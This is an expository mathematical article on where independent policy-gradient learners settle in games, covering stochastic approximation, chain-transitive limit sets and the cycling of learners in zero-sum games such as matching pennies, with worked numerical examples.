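# Where independent policy-gradient learners settle in games: invariant sets instead of a single equilibrium

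## Games, policies and independent learners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include programs that play Go, poker and Diplomacy, as well as robots and traffic. The simplest way to train such agents is as independent learners, each treating the others as part of its environment. Each agent tries actions, collects its own reward and takes policy-gradient steps, which adjust its behaviour in the direction that increases that reward. This method has good convergence guarantees for a single agent. With two or more, the agents may reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, but they may also cycle forever or settle into something more complicated. Analysing these cases requires some game theory and dynamical systems theory.

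### Payoff tables and equilibria

In a normal-form game, the simplest kind, every player picks one action from a finite list, all players pick at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, the standard example, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the sides match and loses one unit to player 2 if they differ.

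| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Each cell lists player 1's payoff first. The two payoffs always add to zero, so the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can add to any number. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

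A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. Let player 1 show heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, each tossing privately. The coins match with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q), and player 1's expected payoff works out to

u₁ = (2p−1)(2q−1), with u₂ = −u₁.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own expected payoff by changing its own strategy alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed actions, because in every cell the loser would do better by showing the other side, and these switches cycle through all four cells. Its only equilibrium is p = q = ½, where each player's two actions earn the same expected payoff. For any other pair of strategies, we can measure how much each player could gain by switching. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.75, player 1 earns 0.1 and could earn 0.5 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.4. Player 2 loses 0.1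 and could win 0.2 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.3. The pair is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.4, the larger of the two gains. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) starts from the classical theorem that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theorem does not establish whether any learning process reaches that equilibrium.

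### Games with states

In most tasks, the players' actions change the situation they face. Shapley (1953) introduced a model of this, the stochastic game or Markov game, in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step, the players observe the current state and act simultaneously. Their payoffs and the probability of each possible next state depend on the current state and everyone's actions. Some authors discount later payoffs by a factor γ per step. Others, including Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, let play stop with some probability at every step. The difference is small, because a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on expected totals as a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step.

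A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over a player's actions. In a game with only one state, it is a mixed strategy. A joint policy's value to a player is that player's expected total payoff, and a Nash equilibrium is again a joint policy from which no player gains by changing only their own policy. Shapley proved that stochastic games have an equilibrium in policies of this kind.

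*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which play alternates between two states whatever the players do, with γ = 0.9. In state A they play matching pennies. In state B player 1's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the first row and 2 and −1 in the second, and player 2 pays them. Suppose that in both states player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.25. Player 1 then earns −0.3 on average in A and 1.75 in B, so the values satisfy V(A) = −0.3 + 0.9·V(B) and V(B) = 1.75 + 0.9·V(A). The solution is V(A) = 6.71 and V(B) = 7.79. At equilibrium V(A) is only 4.74. Player 1 does better here because player 2 is playing badly, and the value 6.71 is defined only for this pair of policies, not for either policy alone.

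### The policy-gradient step

A learner does not know the payoff table or the transition probabilities, so it cannot differentiate its expected reward directly. REINFORCE, an estimator that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with sampled play. Let numbers x determine player 1's policy and numbers y player 2's. After an episode in which the players took actions aₜ and bₜ in states sₜ and collected total rewards R₁ and R₂, they update

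x ← P[ x + η₁ · R₁ · Σₜ ∇ₓ log πₓ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

y ← P[ y + η₂ · R₂ · Σₜ ∇_y log π_y(bₜ | sₜ) ]

Here η₁ and η₂ are the two learning rates, and P moves the result to the nearest valid policy if a step would push a probability below 0 or above 1. Daskalakis and colleagues write the zero-sum case with a single reward that one player tries to lower, which only adds a minus sign to that player's update.

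The gradient of the logarithm gives rare actions a larger weight, which exactly offsets their lower frequency. In matching pennies with p = 0.6, q = 0.75 and one round per episode, player 1's estimate is its payoff divided by 0.6 when it shows heads, and minus its payoff divided by 0.4 when it shows tails.

| Round (player 1, player 2) | Probability | Player 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.45 | +1.67 |
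| heads, tails | 0.15 | −1.67 |
| tails, heads | 0.30 | +2.50 |
| tails, tails | 0.10 | −2.50 |

The weighted average is 1.0, which is the true slope of u₁ in p, 2(2q−1), but single estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.8. They vary even more when p is near 0 or 1. At p = 0.01, for example, a round in which player 1 shows heads gives an estimate of magnitude 100. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore mix a little uniform exploration into each policy, which keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum and the variance bounded.

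Player 2's slope at the same point is −2(2p−1) = −0.4. With η₁ = 0.01 and η₂ = 0.05, one step takes p on average from 0.60 to 0.61 and q from 0.75 to 0.73. Player 1 moves further towards the side that player 2 favours, while player 2 moves away from the side that player 1 favours. The speed ratio κ is the faster learner's rate divided by the slower one's, which is 5 here.

### What makes the learners independent

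Player 1's update does not use player 2's policy or actions. Daskalakis and colleagues base their protocol for independent learning on this property. In each episode, both players choose policies without consulting each other, and the game runs once under those policies. Each player then sees the states, its own actions and the rewards, but not the other player's actions.

They also limit memory, because secrecy alone would still let two players follow a prearranged sequence of actions, reconstruct the whole game from the rewards, and compute an equilibrium separately. Each player may store only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors, and must keep them private. They concede that this restriction is hard to state precisely, but plain policy gradient satisfies it on any reading, since each player keeps only one parameter vector.

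Daskalakis and colleagues reserve the term strong independence for the case in which the players cannot even agree beforehand on different roles, such as who takes larger steps or who explores more. Players who chose the rates of 0.01 and 0.05 above together would not be strongly independent. The distinction matters because Daskalakis and colleagues' convergence theorem requires one player to learn much more slowly than the other.

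Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) define independence in much the same way in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. They study "radically uncoupled" learners, who cannot observe one another's policies, losses, value functions or random bits and have no shared randomness or communication. This excludes some methods that look decentralised, such as V-learning. Each player in V-learning learns from its own data, but the players must all draw the same random index into the training history to carry out the finished policy. In the most restrictive case, the minimal-information setting of Ozdaglar and colleagues, a player may not even know that it has an opponent.

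### Why each learner's problem keeps moving

When every policy except one is fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, an ordinary one-player problem. Its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the other players' choices, and its optimal policy is exactly a best response to them. Garrido-Merchán states this as a proposition and adds that every run in which the agents learn simultaneously violates its assumption that the other policies are fixed. In the two-state game above, if player 1 keeps its policy while player 2 learns equilibrium play, player 1's value in state A falls from 6.71 to 4.74. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) attributes the loss of single-agent algorithms' convergence guarantees to this drift in an agent's return. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it was collected against the opponents' earlier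 policies.

Daskalakis and colleagues show that in zero-sum stochastic games, if the opponent's policy is fixed and there is enough exploration to reach the relevant states, a policy with a nearly zero gradient is nearly a best response, much as in the single-agent case. A learner facing a fixed opponent therefore has no bad local optima to get stuck in. The single-agent convergence proof still fails when both players learn, because it needs one fixed function that improves at every step, and the other player's learning changes that function after every step.

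Exact information does not solve this problem. The same paper cites a result Anne Condon published in 1990 on games in which only one player moves in each state. Even when both players know exactly how good each action is against the current opponent, they can cycle without approaching equilibrium if they simultaneously improve their policies or simultaneously switch to a best response. The process converges if one player improves step by step while the other always best-responds.

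### The joint gradient field

To follow all the learners together, put their gradients side by side in one vector:

F(x, y) = ( ∇ₓ u₁ , ∇_y u₂ ).

This joint gradient field gives the direction in which the whole group moves on average at each joint policy, and the flow is the continuous motion that always follows this direction. If player 2 learns κ times as fast as player 1, the second component is multiplied by κ. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use the same field in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, written with losses in place of rewards, and note that there is no reason to expect it to be the gradient of any single function.

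Matching pennies shows why. There F = ( 2(2q−1), −2(2p−1) ), and the rates at which its two components change form a two-by-two matrix, the Jacobian:

| | per unit of p | per unit of q |
|---|---|---|
| **change in player 1's slope** | 0 | 4 |
| **change in player 2's slope** | −4 | 0 |

If F were the gradient of some function φ(p, q), the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian would be the mixed second derivatives of φ, which are equal for a smooth function. The entries are 4 and −4, so no such φ exists.

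The field at four points around the equilibrium, each at a distance of ¼, shows the same thing. It is (0, −1) at (0.75, 0.5), (−1, 0) at (0.5, 0.25), (0, 1) at (0.25, 0.5), and (1, 0) at (0.5, 0.75). Drawn as arrows, these vectors circle the equilibrium clockwise. No function can increase all the way around such a loop, because it would have to be higher on returning to its starting point than it was at the start.

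Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, in which the players jointly climb a single function called the potential. In matching pennies the symmetric part is zero, leaving only rotation. A two-by-two game can be checked by adding each player's payoffs on the main diagonal of the table and subtracting those on the other diagonal. F is a gradient exactly when the two players' results are equal. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 3 + 1 − 5 − 0 = −1, so the game has a potential even though it is general-sum. The potential is φ = −pq − p − q, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperating, and the flow climbs it to mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the second player's result is always minus the first's, so F is a gradient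 only if both are zero.

F is zero at any equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. It can be nonzero at an equilibrium on the boundary, such as mutual defection, where F is (−1, −1) and the joint policy stays fixed only because no probability can fall below zero.

Actual learners take finite, noisy steps, so they follow the flow only roughly. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and a run in general approaches a chain-transitive set of the flow, which may be a point, a loop or something more complicated. In a potential game, the potential function keeps rising along the flow, which rules out endless cycling. Most games have no such function, and for them the definitions so far do not determine where the joint policy goes in the long run.

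## Why noisy learning ends in a chain-transitive set

Most games have no potential, but the flow still restricts where a run can end up if the learning rates shrink over time. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories and Chain Recurrent Flows, with Applications*, proved this with no assumption about the field except some smoothness. They showed that late in a run, the learners' path stays close to the flow over any fixed length of time, and that such a path can keep returning only to points in a chain-transitive set.

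### The update as field plus noise

Put both players' parameters into one vector z = (x, y). Away from the edges of the policy set, where the projection P does nothing, the REINFORCE update of both players is

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + ηₙ · ( F(zₙ) + Uₙ ).

Here ηₙ is the step size at step n, F is the joint gradient field, and Uₙ is the noise, meaning the sampled estimate minus its expected value. In the earlier matching-pennies example, player 1's true slope is 1.0, so the noise in the four possible estimates is +0.67, −2.67, +1.50 or −3.50. These values average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. F already includes any fixed speed ratio κ, so the form of the update does not change. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced such recursions, now called Robbins–Monro schemes, in 1951.

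Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, assume that F is Lipschitz, which means that its change between two points is at most a constant L times the distance between them. They also assume that the run stays in a bounded region, that the noise has mean zero given the past and bounded variance, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

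Probabilities are bounded, but the softmax parameters that many learners adjust are not. A softmax learner that learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma pushes its parameter for defection towards infinity. The projection P causes a different difficulty, because it changes the direction of motion at the edge of the policy set. Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022) handle both cases in *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games*. In their scheme, each player adds up its gradient steps in an auxiliary vector and maps that vector to a policy. The projected update is similar, but it clips the policy after every step and continues from the clipped value. Their limit-set result covers players who observe only their own payoffs, in all games that satisfy a condition they call subcoercivity.

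### Two conditions on the step sizes

The step sizes must satisfy

Σ ηₙ = ∞ and Σ ηₙ² < ∞.

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the run can travel as far as the flow would take it. Steps of 1/n² add up to only about 1.64, so a run could stall before reaching an equilibrium. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the noise dies out. If σ is the standard deviation of a single estimate, the total noise after step n has a variance of about σ² · Σₖ≥ₙ ηₖ². For ηₙ = 1/n this is about σ²/n. With σ = 1.8, as for player 1 above, the standard deviation of all future noise is 0.18 after 100 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

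Step sizes of the form n⁻ˢ satisfy both conditions when ½ < s ≤ 1. A constant step size fails the second. At η = 0.01, every hundred updates add noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, however long the run has lasted.

### How a run follows the flow

To compare the run with the flow, place each point zₙ at a time equal to the sum of the step sizes so far, and join successive points by straight lines. With ηₙ = 1/n, a thousand steps cover 7.5 units of flow time and a million steps cover 14.4. Write Z(t) for the interpolated path and Φₕ(z) for the point that the flow reaches from z after time h. The path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory if, for every T > 0,

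max over 0 ≤ h ≤ T of ‖ Z(t+h) − Φₕ(Z(t)) ‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

If the flow starts at the run's position at time t and both move for a fixed time T, the largest gap between them over that window must approach zero as t grows. The comparison restarts at every t, so the run need not stay near any single trajectory forever, because small errors can add up over infinitely many windows.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, prove that a whole family of gradient methods has this property with probability 1. Taking straight steps along a curved trajectory introduces an error, but over a window of fixed length T this error shrinks in proportion to the step size. The flow can magnify any error by a factor of at most e^(LT), which is constant for fixed T. The remaining error comes from accumulated noise. With ηₙ = 1/n, a window of length 1 that starts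 at step 10,000 ends near step 27,200. By Kolmogorov's inequality, the chance that the noise in player 1's estimates shifts p by more than 0.1 at any point in this window is at most 2%. The bound for the next window is 0.75%, and the bounds for all windows from step 10,000 on add up to about 3%. The sum is finite for any positive threshold, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the noise exceeds the threshold in only finitely many windows. Leslie and Collins take the corresponding propositions from Michel Benaïm's lecture notes, *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*.

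### Chains

For ε > 0 and T > 0, an (ε,T)-chain from a to b is a finite list of points y₀, …, yₖ and times t₀, …, tₖ₋₁, each at least T, such that

- y₀ lies within ε of a,
- the flow started at yᵢ arrives, after time tᵢ, within ε of yᵢ₊₁, for every i from 0 to k−1,
- yₖ = b.

A chain from a to b follows the flow for at least time T, jumps by less than ε, follows the flow again, and so on until it reaches b. A set S is internally chain transitive if it is compact and invariant and if chains inside S connect every point of S to every other, however small ε is and however large T is. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) uses the same definition for learning in games.

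Hsieh and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which S is a compact invariant set and the flow restricted to S has no attractor smaller than S. To see why the definitions agree, suppose S contains a smaller attractor A. If ε is small and T is long, the flow undoes each jump away from A before the next one, so chains that start in A stay near it and cannot reach every point of S. Conversely, suppose that for some ε and T no chain leads from a to b, and let R be the set of points that chains from a can reach. After time T the flow carries every point of R to a place at least ε inside R. Because the flow maps R into its own interior, R contains an attractor, which is smaller than S because b lies outside R.

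A single rest point passes both tests trivially, and a limit cycle also passes. From any point a on the cycle, the flow reaches any point b on it without jumps, and if it arrives in less than time T, it can keep going around until it reaches b after at least T. No smaller part of the cycle is invariant.

A loop can consist of three rest points A, B and C, with one trajectory running from A to B, one from B to C and one from C to A. The flow alone never completes a lap, because each trajectory takes infinitely long to leave one rest point and to arrive at the next. A chain can complete the lap by jumping from A onto the outgoing trajectory, following it until it comes within ε of B, jumping onto the next trajectory, and continuing in the same way. The loop is therefore chain transitive. Without the trajectory from C back to A, the set is not chain transitive, because C attracts every nearby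 point of the set. This makes C alone a smaller attractor, and no chain leads from C to A.

A set of two separate rest points is also not chain-transitive. The flow moves neither point, so if they are a distance 1 apart, a chain with jumps smaller than 0.5 cannot get from one to the other. Each point is an attractor for the flow restricted to the pair, because the other point is not nearby. A run can still move back and forth between the neighbourhoods of two equilibria forever, but its limit set then also includes points along the way between them.

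### The limit-set theorem

Benaïm and Hirsch proved that the limit set of a bounded asymptotic pseudotrajectory is connected, compact and internally chain transitive. The main idea of the proof is to turn the run into a chain between any two limit points a and b. The run comes close to a at some late time and to b at some later time. We can cut the path between these times into pieces of length between T and 2T, and replace each piece with the true trajectory from its starting point. Each true trajectory ends within ε of the next piece's start, so the result is an (ε,T)-chain from near a to near b. A compactness argument then moves the chain into the limit set itself.

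They also prove a converse, that under a mild condition on the space, every connected internally chain transitive set is the limit set of some asymptotic pseudotrajectory. Any sharper result therefore has to use properties of the noise or the particular algorithm, in addition to the tracking property.

When two players have two actions each, the joint policy (p, q) moves in a plane, which restricts its limit set. Benaïm and Hirsch show that if the rest points are isolated, every point of the limit set is a rest point, a point on a closed orbit, or part of a loop of rest points and trajectories. The limit set cannot contain a trajectory that spirals towards a closed orbit. It can be a whole ring of closed orbits, although no trajectory of the flow has such a limit set.

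Another of their planar results rules out cycles when the flow shrinks areas, which happens if the diagonal entries of the Jacobian have a negative sum. In a two-action game, each player's payoff is linear in its own probability, so both entries are zero and the result does not apply. Subtracting penalties of λ(p−½)² and λ(q−½)² for unbalanced play from the players' payoffs in matching pennies makes each diagonal entry −2λ, and a run that stays off the edges of the square must then converge to (½, ½).

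### A circle with one rest point

Let an angle θ move around a circle with speed

dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ.

The speed is zero at the rest point θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the angle always moves in the same direction. The equation has the exact solution cot(θ(t)/2) = cot(θ(0)/2) − t. Starting from θ = 0.1, where the cotangent is about 20, the angle passes the far side of the circle at t = 20 and comes within 0.1 of the rest point from the other side at t = 40. It then keeps getting closer, ever more slowly, but never passes the rest point, and every other trajectory also tends to θ = 0.

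The whole circle is still chain transitive. From any point, a chain can follow the flow until just short of the rest point, make a small jump across it, and follow the flow round again. The rest point is not an attractor, because an angle just beyond it moves away and travels all the way round before it returns. The possible limit sets are therefore the rest point and the full circle, so the theorem allows a noisy run to circulate forever, even though no trajectory of the flow does.

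This can happen, as in a similar system due to John Ball that Benaïm and Hirsch describe. Its angle has speed cos²θ + h(t), where h is a push that fades to zero. If h is never negative and its total over time is infinite, as for h(t) = 1/t, the angle increases without limit and the limit set is the whole circle. If the push fades exponentially fast, the angle settles at one of the two rest points. For the speed 1 − cos θ, adding a constant push h makes one lap take 2π/√(2h + h²), which is 44 units of time at h = 0.01 and 444 at h = 0.0001. As a push fades, the laps therefore get longer, and the angle spends almost all its time near the rest point.

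Random noise pushes both ways, so the outcome is less obvious. *One-dimensional System Arising in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karatapanis, 2018) studies drifts that behave like |x|ᵏ near a rest point, with steps n⁻ˢ. If s is below ½ + 1/(2k), the run converges to the rest point with probability zero. Above this threshold, it converges with positive probability, provided that at late times it can still come near the rest point on the side where the drift points toward it. Close to zero, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so k = 2 and the threshold is ¾.

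The threshold comes from comparing the distance the run still has to cover with the noise still to come. After flow time t, the drift leaves the angle with a distance of about 2/t to cover. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, a million steps give the following.

| Step size | Flow time covered | Distance still to go | Standard deviation of remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^−0.6 | 626 | 0.0032 | 0.56 |
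| n^−0.9 | 30 | 0.066 | 0.0045 |

With s = 0.6, the remaining noise is over a hundred times the remaining distance and will almost certainly carry the angle across. Since the run cannot converge to the rest point, its limit set must be the full circle by the limit-set theorem, and the angle goes round forever with probability 1. With s = 0.9, the noise is about 15 times smaller than the distance, and the run can converge to the rest point.

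### Why minimising one function is the easy case

Suppose F is minus the gradient of a function f. Along the flow, f falls at the rate ‖∇f‖², so it falls everywhere except at critical points. If a chain returns to its start, its jumps must raise f by as much in total as the flow lowers it.

For f(z) = z²/2, gradient flow multiplies z by e^(−t) over time t. Suppose a chain starts at the minimum and alternates between flowing for at least T = 1 and jumping by at most ε. If ε = 0.1, the chain stays within 0.1/(1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.16 of the minimum, because at that distance one unit of flow removes 0.1, as much as the largest jump can add. If ε = 0.01, it stays within 0.016. This bound goes to zero as ε does, leaving only the rest point.

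Hsieh and colleagues prove the general version, that if f is smooth enough and its critical points form a compact set, then every internally chain transitive set consists of critical points and f is constant on it. Without enough smoothness, f could change value along a connected set of critical points, and a chain could climb along that set by tiny jumps. If the critical points are isolated, the run converges to one of them. Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the limit-set result in the same way to prove convergence in potential games, where the potential rises, whereas f falls. No such function exists for the circle, for the same reason that matching pennies has none.

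### Attractors capture runs, and unstable sets lose them

When a flow has several chain-transitive sets, the limit-set theorem does not determine which of them a run approaches. Hsieh and colleagues add two results that narrow the choice. One is that every attractor has a neighbourhood such that, for any α > 0, a run starting there converges to the attractor with probability at least 1 − α if the step sizes are small enough. Near any attractor, some energy function decreases along the flow. Noise can raise the energy, but smaller steps reduce the total increase it can cause, and a run that never gains enough energy to leave the neighbourhood converges to the attractor.

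A rest point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts. In matching pennies with the penalty λ, they are −2λ ± 4i at (½, ½), so the equilibrium attracts nearby runs. A limit cycle can also be an attractor, and some games have attractors that contain no equilibrium. Leslie and Collins note that a run that starts further away still has a positive chance of ending in a given attractor if it can reach the attractor's basin at arbitrarily late times. If there is a single attractor whose basin is the whole space, it contains the limit set with probability 1. With several attractors, these results do not give the chance of ending in each, which depends on the starting point and on the noise in the early, large steps.

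The other result, a theorem of Robin Pemantle stated by Leslie and Collins, gives conditions under which the run has probability zero of converging to an unstable rest point. Here, unstable means that the flow moves away from the point exponentially fast in at least one direction. The theorem requires that F is continuously differentiable near the point, the step sizes lie between two constant multiples of n⁻ˢ with s above ½ and at most 1, the noise is bounded, and the noise pushes in every direction. The last condition means that, for some fixed c > 0, the expected value of the positive part of Uₙ · e is at least c for every unit vector e. Hsieh and colleagues prove the same for unstable closed orbits and other unstable invariant sets.

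At the equilibrium of matching pennies, the pair of estimates is (2, −2), (−2, −2), (2, 2) or (−2, 2) with equal probability. The expected positive part in the direction of a unit vector e = (e₁, e₂) is the larger of |e₁| and |e₂|, which is at least 1/√2, so the noise condition holds. The theorem does not apply, because the eigenvalues are ±4i and the flow neither approaches the equilibrium nor moves away from it.

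For softmax learners, the noise condition fails near pure strategies. One REINFORCE step in matching pennies changes p by roughly η times a random amount whose typical size is (p(1−p))^1.5, which is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.99. With so little noise, a run can get stuck at an unstable corner of the policy space. Leslie and Collins make this point about a related algorithm by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, which uses rewards to update the strategy directly and can converge to a pure joint strategy that is not an equilibrium.

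### The same candidates for other gradient methods

Designers of learning algorithms have tried to stop cycling by changing the gradient step. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. The optimistic method is nearly the same but saves a gradient evaluation by reusing the previous gradient for the trial step. Hsieh and colleagues show that both are Robbins–Monro schemes with the same field F plus a small systematic error. For extra-gradient, the trial point is about ηₙ‖F‖ from the original point, so the gradients at the two points differ by at most L·ηₙ‖F‖, plus a term from the noise. This error goes to zero as ηₙ does. Updating the players in turn instead of simultaneously has a similarly small effect.

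All these methods therefore follow the same flow and have the same candidate limit sets, but they can still end up in different ones. For the min-max problem with objective xy, where the flow circles the origin, gradient steps without noise spiral outwards to some circle, while extra-gradient steps spiral in to the origin. Both outcomes agree with the theorem, because every point of the plane belongs to a chain-transitive set and there is no bounded attractor. When a flow has attractors, they attract nearby runs of every method in the family.

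Hsieh and colleagues also cover a method that estimates gradients from payoffs alone, by trying a random point at distance δₙ from the current one. The variance of these estimates is of order 1/δₙ², so δₙ has to shrink more slowly than the step size. With ηₙ = 1/n and δₙ = n^(−1/3), the noise terms ηₙ²/δₙ² have a finite sum, and the run again follows the flow.

### Long runs and constant steps

The theorem gives no bound on how long a run takes to come close to its limit set, and this time can be very long. In the circle example, the flow takes about 40 units of time to go from θ = 0.1 round to the other side of the rest point. With ηₙ = 1/n and no noise, this takes more than 10¹⁷ steps. After a million steps the angle has moved only from 0.10 to about 0.35, so the run would probably seem to have nearly stopped.

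Larger steps cover more flow time, and many training runs use a constant step size. This breaks the condition on the squares, so the noise never dies out and the proofs above no longer apply. However, when Hsieh and colleagues ran their algorithms with constant steps on two small min-max problems, the runs gathered around the same attracting cycles as those with shrinking steps.

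## Zero-sum games at equal learning speeds: closed orbits and outward spirals

In matching pennies, the joint gradient field points around the equilibrium (½, ½), never towards it or away from it. If both players learn at the same speed, the flow follows closed orbits. In an actual run, small deviations from the flow then determine whether the run drifts outwards or inwards.

### Three policy gradients and their orbits

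The flow depends on which parameters the players adjust. If they adjust the probabilities p and q directly, it is dp/dt = 4q−2 and dq/dt = −(4p−2). A softmax learner adjusts the log-odds ℓ₁ = ln(p/(1−p)) instead. A small change in ℓ₁ changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so player 1's gradient with respect to ℓ₁ is p(1−p)(4q−2). Moving ℓ₁ at this speed moves p at the speed

dp/dt = p²(1−p)²(4q−2).

One factor p(1−p) comes from the gradient, and the other from converting a change in ℓ₁ back into a change in p.

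Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade proposed in 2001, removes one of these factors. It measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the parameters, which amounts to dividing the gradient by a quantity called the Fisher information. For the log-odds of a two-action policy the Fisher information is p(1−p), so ℓ₁ moves at speed 4q−2. When both players learn this way, the flow is

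dp/dt = p(1−p)(4q−2), dq/dt = −q(1−q)(4p−2).

This is the replicator dynamic, a standard model in evolutionary biology, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's average payoff. In matching pennies, player 1 earns 2q−1 from heads and (2p−1)(2q−1) on average, so the advantage of heads is (1−p)(4q−2).

The product p(1−p)q(1−q) stays constant along each orbit. In its logarithm, the part that depends on p changes at the rate (1−2p)(4q−2) and the part that depends on q at the rate −(1−2q)(4p−2), and these rates sum to zero. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the edges of the square, so its level sets are closed curves around the equilibrium. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.75 the product is 0.045, and both probabilities swing between 0.24 and 0.76 forever. The other two flows each conserve a different quantity.

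| What the players adjust | Speed of p | Quantity that stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4q−2 | (p−½)² + (q−½)² |
| Log-odds, natural gradient | p(1−p)(4q−2) | p(1−p)q(1−q) |
| Log-odds, ordinary gradient | p²(1−p)²(4q−2) | 1/(p(1−p)) + 1/(q(1−q)) |

With the ordinary softmax gradient, the same start gives almost the same orbit, but p moves four times more slowly near the equilibrium and a hundred times more slowly at p = 0.99. When the learners take gradient steps directly on their probabilities, the orbits are circles, and the largest that fits in the square has radius ½. A trajectory that starts outside that circle runs into an edge, moves along it to the midpoint, and then follows the circle.

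Each of these closed orbits is chain transitive, and so are the equilibrium and any ring of neighbouring orbits. The orbits and the equilibrium together fill the interior of the square, so the limit-set theorem does not rule out any interior point. The starting point alone determines which orbit the flow follows. A fixed speed ratio κ changes the shape of the orbits but leaves them closed.

### Recurrence in larger zero-sum games

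*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extends this to any number of actions, for learners who follow the regularised leader. Each player scores every action by the total payoff it would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises expected score minus a convex penalty. If the penalty is negative entropy, the strategy is a softmax of the scores and the flow is the replicator dynamic.

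Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The players may use different penalties, as long as each penalty is continuous, strictly convex and smooth inside every face of the strategy space. For almost every starting point, the flow then returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

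The proof uses the differences between a player's scores. How fast these differences change depends only on the other player's strategy, so the flow preserves volume in the space of score differences. The differences also stay bounded because the flow keeps a certain quantity constant, which for the replicator dynamic in matching pennies is −½ ln[p(1−p)q(1−q)]. A small ball of starting points therefore keeps its volume while moving in a bounded region, and by a theorem of Henri Poincaré from 1890, almost all its points must return to the ball.

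In matching pennies, recurrent trajectories are closed orbits. In rock-paper-scissors, the joint policy has four free coordinates, and one conserved quantity confines it to a three-dimensional surface, where a trajectory can return near its starting point again and again without ever closing. Recurrence also holds in networks of pairwise zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, even after rescaling each player's payoffs by a positive factor.

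If some actions have probability zero in every equilibrium, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, for strongly convex penalties, the flow drives the probabilities of those actions to zero and approaches the face of the strategy space spanned by the remaining ones. If the game's only equilibrium is pure, the flow converges to that equilibrium.

The theorem applies to natural policy gradient on softmax policies, but not to the ordinary softmax gradient. With two actions, the ordinary gradient corresponds to a penalty that becomes infinite at the edges, which violates the continuity condition. The ordinary gradient's orbits in matching pennies are still closed, as the constant in the table shows.

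### Finite steps push outwards

The min-max problem with objective xy has the same rotation, but x and y are unbounded. One player changes x to lower xy, the other changes y to raise it, and a step of size η takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). Each step follows the tangent to a circle around the origin and ends slightly outside it, multiplying the squared radius x² + y² by 1 + η². At η = 0.1 the squared radius doubles in about 70 steps, or just over one lap, and at η = 0.01 it doubles in about 6,900 steps, or 11 laps. A smaller constant step size slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Gradient noise with total variance σ² adds another η²σ² to the expected squared radius at every step.

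With steps 1/n and no noise, the squared radius grows in total by the factor

(1+1)(1+¼)(1+1/9)… = sinh(π)/π ≈ 3.68,

so the run approaches a circle with 1.92 times its initial radius. Most of this growth comes early, and a run that begins with step 1/100 gains only 1% in squared radius. The run never stops circling, although after a million steps it has completed just over two laps. With steps 1/√n, whose squares have an infinite sum, the squared radius after N steps is N+1 times its initial value.

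In matching pennies the field is four times as strong, so the growth factor is 1+16η². Players who start at (0.6, 0.75) and take exact gradient steps on their probabilities with η = 0.01 reach the circle of radius ½ after about 770 steps. For softmax policies, a natural-gradient step with exact payoffs is the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies each action's probability by e raised to η times its payoff and then rescales. One such step with η = 0.1 takes (0.6, 0.75) to (0.624, 0.742) and lowers the product p(1−p)q(1−q) from 0.0450 to 0.0449. The flow keeps this product constant, so the step has moved the players to a slightly larger orbit.

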